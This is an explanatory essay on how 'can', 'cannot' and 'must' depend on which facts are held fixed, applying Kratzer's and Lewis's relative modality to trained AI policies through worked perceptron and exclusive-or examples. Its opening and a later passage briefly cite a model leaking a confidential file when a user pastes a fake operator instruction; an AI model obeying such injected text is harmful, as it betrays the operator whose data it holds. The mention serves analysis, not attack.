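# What is held fixed when we say a trained AI policy "cannot" act otherwise

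## How "can" and "must" depend on the facts held fixed

Relative modality is the view, in linguistics and the philosophy of language, that a sentence containing a word such as "can", "cannot" or "must" is true or false only relative to a body of facts, which speakers usually leave unstated. Suppose a language model has a confidential file in its input, and someone says "it cannot reveal the file's contents". An engineer judges the sentence true, thinking of one exact request under one exact group of settings, which yields a refusal every time. A security tester judges it false, thinking of any request that a stranger might type to the same model. The two may agree about every recorded output and still disagree about the sentence, because the engineer holds the request fixed and the tester lets it vary.

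The modal base of a "can" or "must" sentence is the set of facts that someone holds fixed when judging it. If nobody states the modal base, an engineer and a tester can argue without actually disagreeing about anything.

### Possible worlds and Kratzer's definitions

The standard way to make this exact uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be. The actual world is one of them, and another is the same except that the tester typed "please" at the end of the request. Semanticists mostly treat worlds as a bookkeeping device, and the encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* remarks that few of them worry about what worlds really are. A proposition is then the set of worlds in which it is true. "Sandy might be home" means that Sandy is home in at least one of the relevant worlds, and "Sandy must be home" means she is home in all of them.

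That leaves the question of which worlds are relevant. English uses "must" for duties, for deductions from evidence and for bodily compulsion. Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argued that the word has a single relative meaning in all these uses, which a different body of facts completes on each occasion. A phrase beginning "in view of" states those facts explicitly. The course notes of Menéndez-Benito (2007), in *Special Topics in Linguistics*, give three examples: in view of the available evidence, John must have been the murderer; in view of what the law provides, John must go to jail; in view of the present state of his nose, John must sneeze. "Can" behaves the same way. The philosopher Weir paraphrases "You can open by moving your knight" by putting "in view of the rules of chess" in front of it.

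Write F for the modal base, as a set of propositions, and ⋂F for the set of worlds in which every proposition in F is true. The members of ⋂F are the accessible worlds. Kratzer's two definitions, in the set notation of the textbook chapter *Major Linguistic Theories of Modality*, then come to this:

- "must p, in view of F" is true when F entails p: ⋂F ⊆ p
- "can p, in view of F" is true when p is compatible with F: ⋂F ∩ p ≠ ∅

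"Must p" is true if p holds in every accessible world, and "can p" is true if p holds in at least one. Strictly, the base is a function f that assigns a set of propositions f(w) to each world w, because the same phrase refers to different facts in different circumstances. For example, "In view of the present state of his nose, John must sneeze" is true today but false next week, when John has recovered.

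Adding a fact to F can remove worlds from ⋂F but never add any. So a true "must" stays true when facts are added to F, and a true "can" stays true when facts are removed. The engineer is more inclined to say "cannot" because the engineer's list of fixed facts is longer.

If every proposition in the base is true, the actual world is accessible (*Major Linguistic Theories of Modality* calls such a base "realistic"), so relative to that base a system can do whatever it in fact does. The definitions give bad results only if the base contradicts itself, because then no world is accessible, so everything "must" happen and nothing "can". Kratzer spent the second half of her paper trying to avoid this result. She evidently stood by the rest, since she notes that the version in her 2012 book *Modals and Conditionals* has only stylistic changes.

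The second definition uses a weak "can", which is satisfied if the system does the act in at least one accessible world, even by sheer luck. A strong "can" would require the system to do the act reliably and not by accident. It is an open question in philosophy whether the weak notion is ever the right account of ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* lists several recent challengers. Saying that a system "cannot" do something in the weak sense is a strong claim, because it rules out lucky successes too.

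### From "cannot do otherwise" to "must"

Let a be the proposition that the system performs some particular act, and let ¬a be the set of worlds where it does anything else, including nothing. To say that the system cannot do otherwise than a, in view of F, is to deny that ¬a is compatible with F:

⋂F ∩ ¬a = ∅, which holds exactly when ⋂F ⊆ a

The left side means that no accessible world lies outside a. Every accessible world therefore lies inside a, which is the definition of "must a, in view of F". Logicians call "can" and "must" duals because "cannot not" is equivalent to "must", and "need not" is equivalent to "can refrain". So anyone who claims that a system cannot do otherwise is claiming a necessity, and needs to support it as they would any other claim of necessity.

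"It cannot do otherwise than refuse in these exact words" is a much stronger claim than "It cannot reveal the file's contents," because it leaves open only a single reply instead of excluding just one sort of output. People easily move from one claim to the other, partly because "it had no choice" can mean either in ordinary talk.

Both are universal claims about the accessible worlds, so one accessible counterexample refutes either. A transcript containing the file's contents refutes the claim, but only if every fact in the base held during that exchange. A leak under a different request refutes the tester's target, "whatever anyone types, it cannot reveal the file", but not the engineer's narrower claim, because the world of that leak is not accessible from the engineer's base.

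Showing that a policy cannot comply is harder. A thousand refusals show that it refuses in a thousand accessible worlds, but unless those are all the accessible worlds, an argument is still needed that it refuses in the rest. Testing them all is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 different requests just ten fragments long.

### Lewis on speaking Finnish

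The best-known philosophical case for the relativity of "can" comes from *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976), which appeared a year before Kratzer's paper and argues that travel to the past involves no contradiction. Lewis's time traveller, Tim, hates his grandfather and goes back to 1920 to kill him. One winter day in 1921, Tim waits beside the route of Grandfather's daily walk. He has a good rifle and long practice, and Grandfather is twenty yards away. By any ordinary standard, Tim can kill him. But Grandfather died in his bed in 1957, so Tim cannot kill him in 1921. It seems that Tim both can and cannot kill Grandfather.

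Lewis argued that whether something "can" happen depends on which facts we hold fixed. To say that it can happen is to say that it is "compossible" with certain facts, meaning jointly possible with them. For example, Lewis's larynx and nervous system, unlike an ape's, do not rule out speaking Finnish, so given those facts alone he can speak it. But he cannot speak it given that he never learned the language, so nobody should take him to Helsinki as an interpreter.

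Lewis has the same throat and the same ignorance of Finnish whether we say he can or cannot speak it. The teaching text *Contextualism and Ability* assigns the two verdicts to different conversations, one comparing him with other animals and the other with native speakers. It likens this to "I packed everything", which a traveller can truthfully say of a suitcase even though the bookshelves are still at home, because "everything" covers only what the conversation is about.

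Tim's case works the same way. Grandfather dies in some accessible worlds when the base includes Tim's rifle, training and clear view, but in none once we add the fact that Grandfather survived 1921.

That last move would work for any act. If the base includes the fact that someone will not write a book this summer, it follows that she cannot write one, however much talent and free time she has. When the base already contains the outcome, "cannot do otherwise" is trivially true. In *Introduction to the Special Issue*, from an anniversary issue on Lewis's paper, Garrett and Joaquin (2026) ask whether one might question his relativistic theory of "can", and Garrett presses this very point in a separate article in the issue. If a garden gate stood open all day, it follows that nobody closed it, but not that nobody could have. Likewise, the fact that a model did not reveal a file on Tuesday does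 not belong in the base of a claim about what it could have revealed that day.

Garrett also objects to the Finnish example itself. A man could wake up one day fluent in Finnish without contradiction, so never having learned the language is logically compatible with speaking it. Kratzer's definitions use logical compatibility, so they wrongly imply that Lewis can speak Finnish even in view of never having learned it. The objection is sound, but the natural repair is to add to the facts held fixed a regularity everyone takes for granted, that people do not speak languages they never learned. Together, these facts entail that Lewis does not speak Finnish, so it is true that he cannot.

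Claims about machines need the same correction. A network's weights alone entail nothing about what appears on the screen. One also has to assume that the chips carry out the arithmetic correctly, as people who say "given these weights, it cannot" nearly always do.

### How a conversation selects the base

Speakers sometimes say which facts they are holding fixed, using phrases like "in view of", "according to" or "given". Usually they don't, and listeners work it out from the purpose of the conversation and what the speaker could sensibly mean. For example, a hospital notice that visitors have to leave by six is about the regulations, while a man who says he has to sneeze is talking about his physical state.

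A base can also change in mid-conversation. In a later paper, Lewis called the mechanism the "rule of accommodation" and illustrated it with a master who tells a slave what is permissible. The boundary of the permissible shifts, if necessary, to make what the master has said true. Lewis extended the idea to "can" and "must". Suppose that a meeting has been discussing what the model can do with the requests on a test list, and someone says, "It can also leak the file if the user pastes in a fake instruction from the operator." Nobody objects that fake instructions are not on the list. The list drops out of the base, and people can no longer safely repeat the "cannot" they all accepted a minute earlier. It is harder to put the list back. After the fake instruction has been mentioned, a person who goes on saying "it cannot leak" sounds evasive, even if the remark was true when only the listed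 requests were being considered.

When a man menaced by a crocodile asks whether he can escape, he is asking with certain facts held fixed, such as the state of his legs, the distance to the bank and the speed of the crocodile. He can't alter any of these in the next ten seconds, and relative to them his question has an answer. James Van Cleve, whom Garrett quotes, complained that on Lewis's theory there would be no fact about whether the man can escape, only that he can relative to some facts and cannot relative to others. This complaint has more force when speakers with different purposes share one sentence, as the engineer and the tester do. They then need to spell out the "in view of".

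The modal base alone does not settle every use of "must", so Kratzer later added a ranking of worlds. *Modality and Language* illustrates the problem with a parking offence. A city forbids double parking and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double parked, so it seems true that Robin must pay a fine. But if the accessible worlds are only those that conform to the bylaws, nobody double parks in any of them, so Robin never pays a fine and the sentence is false. Kratzer set out her remedy in the 1980s and again in *Modality* (1991, superseded by a 2012 revision). The modal base contains what has actually happened, including Robin's offence. An "ordering source", here the bylaws, then ranks the accessible worlds from better to worse, and "must" requires p only in the favoured ones. The ranking can also go by how normal a world is. Someone who says that a program cannot print its own password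 file is probably setting aside worlds in which a stray particle flips a bit in memory, which are compatible with the program's code but rank very low.

### Circumstances and knowledge

"It cannot be the model, we checked the logs" and "it cannot reveal the file's contents" both use "cannot", but they are different kinds of claim. The base of the first consists of what the speakers know: which requests came in, what went out, and when the file appeared on a public website. Linguists call such a base epistemic. A base made of conditions in the world, whether or not anyone knows them, is circumstantial. Von Fintel (2003), in *Epistemic Modals and Conditionals*, gives a clear everyday example of an epistemic claim, "The person approaching cannot be Fred", which expresses a conclusion from what the speaker knows rather than a limit on Fred's abilities.

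Each reading of "cannot" can be true when the other is false. We may know from logs that the model was switched off all weekend, and so conclude that it cannot have been the source of the leak, even though the same model would print the file if asked twice. Conversely, a model with every setting frozen may be able to print only one particular sentence, while the people about to run it have no idea which sentence that is. They will say that it might refuse and it might not. They say "might" because they don't know what the model will print, and this is not evidence that the model could do either.

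In English, this confusion is more likely when a report on a model uses a bare "cannot" than when it uses a bare "can". *Modality and Language* observes that "Sandy cannot be home" easily works as a remark about the evidence, whereas "Sandy can be home" hardly does. Epistemic claims also depend on whose knowledge counts. The engineers' logs may rule out the model while the public's evidence does not.

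A third common base consists of rules, and linguists call it deontic. "The assistant cannot give legal advice" may mean only that the company forbids it. The assistant might still give legal advice despite the rule, just as drivers can double-park despite a bylaw against it.

### The parts of a trained system

Circumstantial claims about a trained system depend on a fairly short list of facts. These facts are easiest to understand in the order they arise as people build and run the system.

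The architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic the network has, how large each layer is, and which operations connect them. It doesn't specify the weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, set by training. A training program starts with random weights, measures how badly the network's predictions fit a batch of examples from the training data, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The training distribution is the source of the examples. A training run is one execution of this procedure. Each run has its own starting weights, order of examples and random numbers, so two runs with the same architecture and data normally end with different weights.

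Architecture and weights together determine the policy, the mapping from inputs to outputs or to probabilities of outputs. A language model's input is the prompt, which is all the text given to the model at that moment: the operator's instructions, the confidential file, and the user's request. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities.

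After the model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token, a separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one. It may take the most probable token, or it may sample one at random according to the probabilities. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the process. The random draws come from a generator that computes its numbers from a starting value, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

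With A for the architecture, D for the training data, r for everything particular to one training run, x for the prompt and s for the seed, the chain is:

- weights = Train(A, D, r)
- policy = the mapping that A and the weights compute
- output = Decode(policy, x, s)

The background conditions are whatever surrounds the model when someone tests it, including the prompt format, the decoding rule, and any tools and filters. Philosophers draw a related distinction for people. A trained tennis player with no racquet, miles from a court, still has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general ability to serve, but lacks the specific ability. A model without an email tool is in a similar position with respect to sending email. The encyclopedia reserves "ability" for agents, but Kratzer's definitions also cover things that are not agents, such as a glass that can break, so they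 apply to a network whether or not it counts as an agent.

The engineer in the opening example can now state a full base: the architecture, weights, prompt, decoding rule, seed, and hardware that computes correctly. Together these determine the output, so relative to them the model cannot do otherwise. If the seed is not held fixed and the decoding rule samples, other outputs become possible. If the prompt is not held fixed either, we have the tester's question. If only the architecture is held fixed, the question is what is expressible, meaning which functions some setting of the weights would compute. If the architecture and training data are held fixed but the training run varies, the question is what is learnable, meaning whether training finds such a setting.

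Some of these facts make others redundant. Once the architecture and weights are held fixed, adding the training data doesn't change what the model can or must output, because the data affected the model only through the weights. A person who says "it cannot know the password, the password was not in the training data" is holding the training data fixed but not the weights. Relative to those fixed facts, the claim is false, at least if "know" means only "produce", because the password might be in the prompt or random sampling might produce it.

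## One small trained policy judged against different fixed facts

A language model has far too many weights for anyone to check a "cannot" claim about it by hand, but a single perceptron can have as few as three. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. The version here takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and computes a score:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

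The policy outputs 1 if the score is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Its weights are the numbers w1, w2 and b, and its architecture is the formula with those three numbers left blank. There are only four possible inputs, so the whole policy can be written as a list of four answers. Running it involves no randomness, so no random seed affects its answers after training.

Suppose the weights are (1, 1) with b = −1.5. The unit then gives these answers:

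| Input | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.5 | 1 |

It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and".

### Changing the base under one claim

The claim "it cannot output 1 on (1,0)" is true if we hold the weights and the input fixed. In every possible world with these weights, this input and correct arithmetic, the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Because that is not above 0, the unit must output 0.

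If we hold only the architecture fixed, the same claim is false. If b changes to −0.5 and the other two weights stay the same, the score on (1,0) becomes 0.5 and the unit outputs 1. The unit now computes "or". One such setting is enough, because the unit "can" output 1 if it does so in at least one accessible world.

The shorter claim "it cannot output 1" is true if the weights and the input (1,0) are both fixed. It is false if only the weights are fixed, since the original unit outputs 1 on (1,1). The longer claim is true in both cases because it specifies the input. If someone tests the unit on (1,0) and records only "cannot output 1", readers will probably take the claim to cover all four inputs, which would make it false.

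### A limit that no weights remove

Letting the weights vary does not make everything possible. The function called exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course, proves that no weights make a single unit compute it. The unit in that chapter outputs 1 when the score is exactly 0, and this one does not, so the inequalities change slightly. To compute exclusive-or, the unit would need all four of these to hold:

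- (0,0) → 0 requires b ≤ 0
- (0,1) → 1 requires w2 + b > 0
- (1,0) → 1 requires w1 + b > 0
- (1,1) → 0 requires w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. In the fourth line, w1 + w2 + b is at most 0. Subtracting the smaller quantity from the larger leaves b > 0, which contradicts the first line. So no weights satisfy all four lines, and relative to the architecture, the unit cannot compute exclusive-or.

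The unit can give each of the four answers with some set of weights, such as 1 on (1,0) or 0 on (1,1), but no single set of weights gives all four. In general, "it can do p" and "it can do q" do not imply "it can do both", because p and q may happen in different accessible worlds. So even if we prove separately that an architecture can do each thing on a list, there may be no single set of weights that does them all.

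A hidden layer, meaning a row of units between the inputs and the output unit, removes this particular limit. Let one hidden unit output 1 if x1 − x2 is above 0, and let another output 1 if x2 − x1 is above 0. The first responds only to (1,0) and the second only to (0,1). An output unit that adds the two and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0 then computes exclusive-or. The proof above is still correct, but its base says "one unit" and the new network has three. (Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have proven limits of their own.)

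### Two training runs on the same data

So far we have not said where the weights come from. Suppose they come from training on three examples: (0,0) with label 0, (0,1) with label 0, and (1,1) with label 1. The data do not include (1,0).

The perceptron rule goes through the examples one at a time. If the unit outputs 0 and the label is 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights and adds 1 to b. If the unit outputs 1 and the label is 0, it subtracts the inputs from the weights and subtracts 1 from b. If the output is right, the rule changes nothing (*Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms*, 2011).

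Start with all three weights at zero and cycle through the examples in the order given:

| Pass | Example | Score | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) → 0 | 0 | 0, right | (0, 0), b = 0 |
| 1 | (0,1) → 0 | 0 | 0, right | (0, 0), b = 0 |
| 1 | (1,1) → 1 | 0 | 0, wrong | (1, 1), b = 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) → 0 | 1 | 1, wrong | (1, 1), b = 0 |
| 2 | (0,1) → 0 | 1 | 1, wrong | (1, 0), b = −1 |
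| 2 | (1,1) → 1 | 0 | 0, wrong | (2, 1), b = 0 |
| 3 | (0,0) → 0 | 0 | 0, right | (2, 1), b = 0 |
| 3 | (0,1) → 0 | 1 | 1, wrong | (2, 0), b = −1 |
| 3 | (1,1) → 1 | 1 | 1, right | (2, 0), b = −1 |

On the fourth pass the scores are −1, −1 and 1, so every output is correct and training ends. The final weights are (2, 0) with b = −1. For (1,0), the input left out of training, this unit's score is 2 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1.

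A second run starts from (1, 1) with b = −1.5 and uses the same examples, order and rule. The scores are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so all three answers are right on the first pass and the rule never changes anything. The unit outputs 0 on (1,0).

If we hold the training data and the rule fixed but let the starting weights vary, then "it cannot output 1 on (1,0)" and "it cannot output 0 on (1,0)" are both false, because the first run outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If we also fix the starting weights at zero and the order of examples, the unit must output 1. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) writes the algorithm with its starting weights as an explicit argument. This helps because "the perceptron rule applied to these data" does not specify a single run.

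A different training order can change the weights without changing the policy. Suppose training starts from zero again but presents (1,1) first, then (0,1), then (0,0). The first correction gives weights (1, 1) with b = 1, the second gives (1, 0) with b = 0, and there are no more mistakes. These weights differ from (2, 0) with b = −1, but the two units agree on all four inputs. So a "cannot" about outputs may hold across several training runs even if each ends with different weights.

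The data and the rule do limit the number of mistakes when training starts from zero. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) states this limit as the perceptron convergence theorem. We can apply it by treating b as the weight on a third input that is always 1, and writing the labels as y = 1 and y = −1. If every example x has length at most R, and some weight vector w* gives y(w*·x) ≥ ρ on every example for some ρ above 0, then the number of mistakes is at most R²‖w*‖²/ρ².

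The proof starts from the fact that each correction adds yx to the current weights w. This raises w·w* by at least ρ, so after k corrections w·w* is at least kρ. Each correction raises ‖w‖² by at most R², because the rule makes a correction only when y(w·x) is zero or negative, so after k corrections ‖w‖ is at most R√k. Since w·w* is never more than ‖w‖‖w*‖, we get kρ ≤ R√k‖w*‖, and rearranging gives the bound.

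For the three examples here, the longest input is (1,1,1), so R² = 3. The weights (2, 0, −1) can serve as w*, with ρ = 1 and squared length 5, so the unit can make at most 15 mistakes during training. It made five in the first run. Other starting weights change the bound but leave it finite. So whatever the starting weights, if training continues until a full pass has no mistakes, the unit must output 0 on (0,0), 0 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,1). The theorem doesn't determine the output on (1,0), because weights that fit all three examples can give either answer there.

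### Two readings of "fixed training distribution"

People who say that a system cannot do something "given its training distribution" may be basing the claim on either of two things. Suppose the distribution here supplies each of the three examples a third of the time and never supplies (1,0).

On one reading, the data that shaped the weights are fixed and the weights themselves may vary. The last few paragraphs held these same facts fixed, and relative to them "it cannot output 1 on (1,0)" is false. A distribution fixes even less than a list of examples does, because the draws could have come out differently. If every draw happened to be (0,0), a unit that started from zero would never make a mistake, would keep its zero weights, and would output 0 on (1,1) as well.

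On the other reading, the weights are fixed and the inputs can vary only within the distribution. This is what people usually mean when they say that a model behaves in some way "on distribution". The claim about (1,0) is then vacuously true, because no accessible world contains that input. It would be equally true that the unit cannot output 0 on (1,0).

So if "it cannot do p on this input" and "it cannot do anything other than p on this input" are both true, the base excludes the input, and neither claim is informative about the unit's behaviour there. For example, the unit from the first training run has weights (2, 0) and b = −1. On the second reading, this unit cannot output 1 on (1,0), yet it outputs 1 if someone types in (1,0). This does not refute the claim, because the typed input lies outside its base, but anyone who relied on the claim for protection against that input would be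 misled.

Claims about inputs that the distribution does supply are not vacuous on the second reading. For example, "It cannot output 0 on (1,1)" is true of both trained units but would be false of a unit with all-zero weights.

### Which bases entail which

Some of these bases contain others. Say that base B2 entails base B1 if B1 holds in every world where B2 holds. B2 is the more detailed of the two, and its accessible worlds are all among those of B1. Two rules follow:

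- If the system cannot do p relative to B1, it cannot do p relative to B2.
- If the system can do p relative to B2, it can do p relative to B1.

Like "cannot", "must" depends on what is held fixed, and philosophers use it this way when they discuss laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* explains that, on a common view, whatever is metaphysically necessary (true however the world might have been) is also necessary relative to the laws of nature, but the reverse doesn't always hold. For example, the actual laws imply that nothing moves faster than light, but physics alone doesn't settle whether there could have been other laws.

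For a trained unit the order looks like this, with each arrow running from a base to one that it entails:

```
weights + input      data + algorithm + seed + hardware
          \            /                 \
           v          v                   v
            weights                   data alone
               |
               v
          architecture
```

The weights entail the architecture only if "the weights" includes where each number goes, because the bare list 1, 1, −1.5 would fit many formulas. "Algorithm" here covers the architecture, the update rule and when to stop, and "seed" covers whatever the run would otherwise pick at random, such as the starting weights and the order of examples. The hardware is included because different chips can round numbers differently. Together, these facts entail the final weights, provided nobody edits them afterwards.

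There is no arrow between the data alone and the weights, because neither entails the other. The two runs above ended with different weights from the same data. Someone could also have typed in (1, 1) with b = −1.5, or trained the unit on all four answers of the "and" function. So neither rule applies between these two bases. The unit cannot have been trained on (1,0) with the label 0 relative to the three examples, but it can relative to the weights. It cannot output 1 on (1,0) relative to the weights, but it can relative to the three examples.

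The exclusive-or proof shows how much the first rule can establish without running any training. No weights in this architecture compute exclusive-or, so no training run on any data, with any seed or hardware, can produce a single unit that does. For example, if training starts from zero weights and presents the four exclusive-or examples in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), the second pass ends with weights (−1, 0) and b = 1. On the third pass the unit gets all four examples wrong, and the four corrections return it to exactly the same weights, so every later pass repeats the third.

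### The fallacy of switching bases

The fallacy is to prove "cannot" on a detailed base and then use it on a less detailed one. For example:

1. With weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5, the unit cannot output 1 on (1,0).
2. So a unit of this kind cannot output 1 on (1,0).

The first line is true, but the argument then uses the first rule backwards. The second line removes the weights from the fixed facts, which allows new possible worlds, including one where b is −0.5 and the unit outputs 1.

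A bad argument of this form can still have a true conclusion. Someone might notice that the unit with weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5 does not compute exclusive-or and correctly conclude that no single unit can. But this observation covers only one of infinitely many settings of the weights. The four inequalities prove the conclusion because they apply to every setting.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, gives the general form of the invalid inference: A is true, and A and B are not possible together, so B is not possible. He thinks Lewis reasons this way when arguing that Tim, the time traveller with the rifle, cannot kill Grandfather because Grandfather lived and nobody can change the past. Here A is that Grandfather lived through 1921, and B is that Tim killed him that year. For the unit, A would be that the weights are (1, 1) with b = −1.5, and B would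 be that it outputs 1 on (1,0).

The pattern is certainly invalid if the conclusion means that B is impossible outright. It is less clear that Lewis makes this mistake. If his conclusion means only that Tim cannot kill Grandfather relative to a base that includes A, it follows, and Lewis says a page later that this is what he means. He allows a speaker to choose either the smaller or the larger set of facts but not to "waver" between them, which rules out switching bases halfway through an argument. The charge seems fair to the sentences that Garrett quotes but not to the paper as a whole.

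Garrett also considers a more generous reading, which he credits to the philosopher Alan Hájek. This reading adds the step that if Tim had killed Grandfather, Grandfather would have both lived through 1921 and been killed. Since that is impossible, the killing must be impossible too. But the added step is unjustified. As Garrett points out, the fact that I lived through yesterday doesn't mean I would still have lived through it if someone had killed me that day.

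People make the same mistake about trained systems when they reach the absurd conclusion that if the unit had output 1 on (1,0), it would have done so with a score of −0.5. Lewis's advice about "what if" questions avoids this. He advises supposing that the thing happened and keeping everything else as close to fixed as consistency allows. If the unit had output 1 on (1,0), then, its weights would have been slightly different. The unit "cannot" output 1 on that input given its exact weights, but with w1 at 1, raising b by just over 0.5, to above −1, would be enough.

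In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that certain networks cannot tell whether the number of 1s among their inputs is odd unless at least one hidden unit is connected to every input. With two inputs, this task is exclusive-or. Readers often committed something like the fallacy by remembering the result as a limit on neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert doubted that networks with more layers would achieve much, but they had not proved it, and they already knew that such networks could compute exclusive-or.

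"Can" claims go wrong in the opposite direction. The zero-start run shows that this architecture can output 1 on (1,0), but not that the unit with weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5 can. In the course slides *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, Yang (2025) guards against a common version of this mistake by saying that one hidden layer is enough "to represent (not learn)" a close approximation of any function. Here "can" is relative to an architecture with as many hidden units as the function needs. It leaves open whether a given algorithm, run on given data, would find the weights.

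## Defining necessity relative to a set of facts, and where the definition fails

Each verdict on the perceptron depended on what certain fixed facts entail, and logicians have a short formula for this. Smiley (1963), in *Relative necessity*, took a single proposition C that states the fixed facts, and counted p as necessary relative to C when it is logically necessary that if C then p. With □ for "it is logically necessary that" and ◇ for "it is logically possible that", the definitions are:

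- p is necessary relative to C: □(C → p)
- p is possible relative to C: ◇(C ∧ p)

Here C → p is false only when C is true and p is false. If C is the conjunction of everything in a modal base, the formulas agree with Kratzer's "must" and "can" about the actual world. *Hale on Logical and Absolute Necessity* (Babbs and Mendelsohn, 2022) notes that her analysis is related to Smiley's. Smiley's formula became the standard account. It handles plain claims well but has problems with sentences that are also about what would have been necessary if the fixed facts had been different.

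### Oddities that do no harm

Any proposition is necessary relative to some C, because C can include it. Hale and Leech (2016) accept this in *Relative Necessity Reformulated*. Relative necessities are easy to define and most are of no interest, so whether one is interesting depends on the choice of C. Leech (2015), in *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality*, gives the example of "Argos necessity", which is necessity relative to the truths about items in a British shop's catalogue. The concept is harmless but has no use. A perceptron's weights, by contrast, are a useful choice of C, because these three numbers determine all four of its answers and anyone can read them before running the unit.

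Logical truths are necessary relative to every C. For example, the unit must either output 1 or not output 1, whether C describes its weights or something unrelated, such as the price of tea. Hale and Leech therefore call something "merely" relatively necessary when C requires it but logic alone does not. It is merely relatively necessary that the unit with weights (1, 1) and b = −1.5 outputs 0 on (1,0).

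C is also necessary relative to itself, because □(C → C) is true whatever C is. So "given its weights, it cannot have other weights" is true but uninformative, since the same holds for any property of any object. People who say something like this often mean the more informative claim that the model cannot change its weights while it answers a request. The base of that claim is the program that runs the model, and the claim would be false if that program kept training the model during use.

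### The argument that every base gives the same "must"

In 1981 Lloyd Humberstone published a group of objections to Smiley's definition, crediting Kit Fine with noticing them first. The most alarming one concerns "factive" necessities. A necessity is factive if whatever it makes necessary is true. Necessity relative to the actual weights is factive, whereas necessity relative to parking rules is not, because drivers break the rules. Humberstone argued that there can be only one factive relative necessity. Take two bases, C1 and C2, and suppose that both give factive necessities:

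1. If □(C1 → p), then p. (This is factivity, assumed for every p.)
2. Put C1 in place of p: if □(C1 → C1), then C1.
3. Logic guarantees □(C1 → C1), so C1 is true.
4. The same steps show that C2 is true.
5. Both are true, so C1 ↔ C2, meaning that each is true if the other is.
6. Therefore □(C1 ↔ C2).
7. Therefore, for every q, □(C1 → q) holds exactly when □(C2 → q) does.

The perceptron is a counterexample to this argument, which implies that it makes no difference which facts we hold fixed. Let C1 state that the unit's weights are (1, 1) with b = −1.5, and let C2 state that it learned from the three training examples by the perceptron rule. Both are true of the second training run. Given C1, the unit must output 0 on (1,0), so by line 7 it would also have to output 0 given C2. It doesn't have to, because the run that started from zero used the same examples and its unit outputs 1.

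Hale and Leech trace the error to line 6, which uses the rule of Necessitation. This rule lets a logician put □ in front of a proposition proved from logic alone. Line 5 was not proved that way, because it depends on line 1, which is true only because C1 happens to be true. In their example, C1 is the law that force equals mass times acceleration. Everything this law strictly implies may well be true, but that is not a theorem of logic. With the perceptron, lines 1 to 5 establish the undisputed facts that the unit has certain weights and learned from certain examples. Line 6 then adds that no unit could have had one without the other. Hale and Leech found the same error in two more of Humberstone's proofs, and their diagnosis seems right.

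### The mixed principle

Another of the objections survives. It needs only the assumption, called the S4 axiom, that whatever is logically necessary is logically necessarily so. A logical necessity follows from any proposition whatever, so if □A is true, then □(B → □A) is true for any B. Let A be C1 → p, and let B be C2:

□(C1 → p) → □(C2 → □(C1 → p))

By Smiley's definition, therefore, whatever is C1-necessary is C2-necessarily C1-necessary, for any C1 and C2. Hale and Leech show how odd this is with "drawer-necessity", necessity relative to the truths about what one man keeps in his top desk drawer. All the pencils in the drawer are blunt, so it is drawer-necessary that they are blunt. This drawer-necessity is then itself physically necessary, even though it depends on what is in the drawer rather than on the laws of physics.

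When the two bases are the same, the principle is that whatever is C-necessary is C-necessarily C-necessary, or, in terms of possibility, that whatever could become possible is already possible. Roberts (2019), in *Relative Necessity and Propositional Quantification*, gives a good counterexample. At some point in recent history, engineers did not have the practical means to make a smartphone, but they did have the means to make tools that would let them make one. So a smartphone was practically impossible, though it was practically possible for it to become practically possible.

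### Naming the weights and describing them

Humberstone thought the trouble came from using a proposition to represent a relation. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds are possible from each starting world, and these can differ from one starting world to another. Smiley's C is a proposition, a single set of worlds that is the same from every starting point, so it loses the information about how the accessible worlds vary.

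The phrase "given its weights" has this ambiguity. Suppose the perceptron's two training runs on the same three examples happen in two possible worlds, u and v. In u, the unit keeps the weights (1, 1) with b = −1.5. In v, it starts from zero and ends with (2, 0) and b = −1. A speaker in u who says "given its weights" may mean the particular weights the unit has in u, or whatever weights it has in the world being considered.

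| Reading | Worlds accessible from u | Worlds accessible from v |
|---|---|---|
| "these very weights", said in u | those with (1, 1), b = −1.5 | those with (1, 1), b = −1.5 |
| "its weights, whatever they are" | those with (1, 1), b = −1.5 | those with (2, 0), b = −1 |

Let p be the proposition that the unit outputs 0 whenever its input is (1,0), and assume correct arithmetic throughout. In u, p is necessary on both readings. The mixed principle then implies that it is necessary, relative to the training examples, that p is necessary relative to the weights.

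On the first reading, this is true and harmless. Different training could not change the score that the weights (1, 1) with b = −1.5 give on (1, 0). That score is the same in v as in u, even though the unit has different weights in v.

On the second reading it is false, because world v is compatible with the training examples, and in v the unit's weights require it to output 1 on (1,0). So the weights make p necessary in u, but the examples do not make it necessary that the weights make p necessary. Smiley's definition validates the mixed principle because a fixed C can express only the first reading.

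Ordinary sentences can have this ambiguity. Suppose someone says of the unit in u, "Even if training had started from zero, it could not have output 1 on (1,0), given its weights." The sentence is true, though strange to say, if "its weights" names (1, 1) and −1.5, but false if the phrase describes whatever weights the unit would have had in that case.

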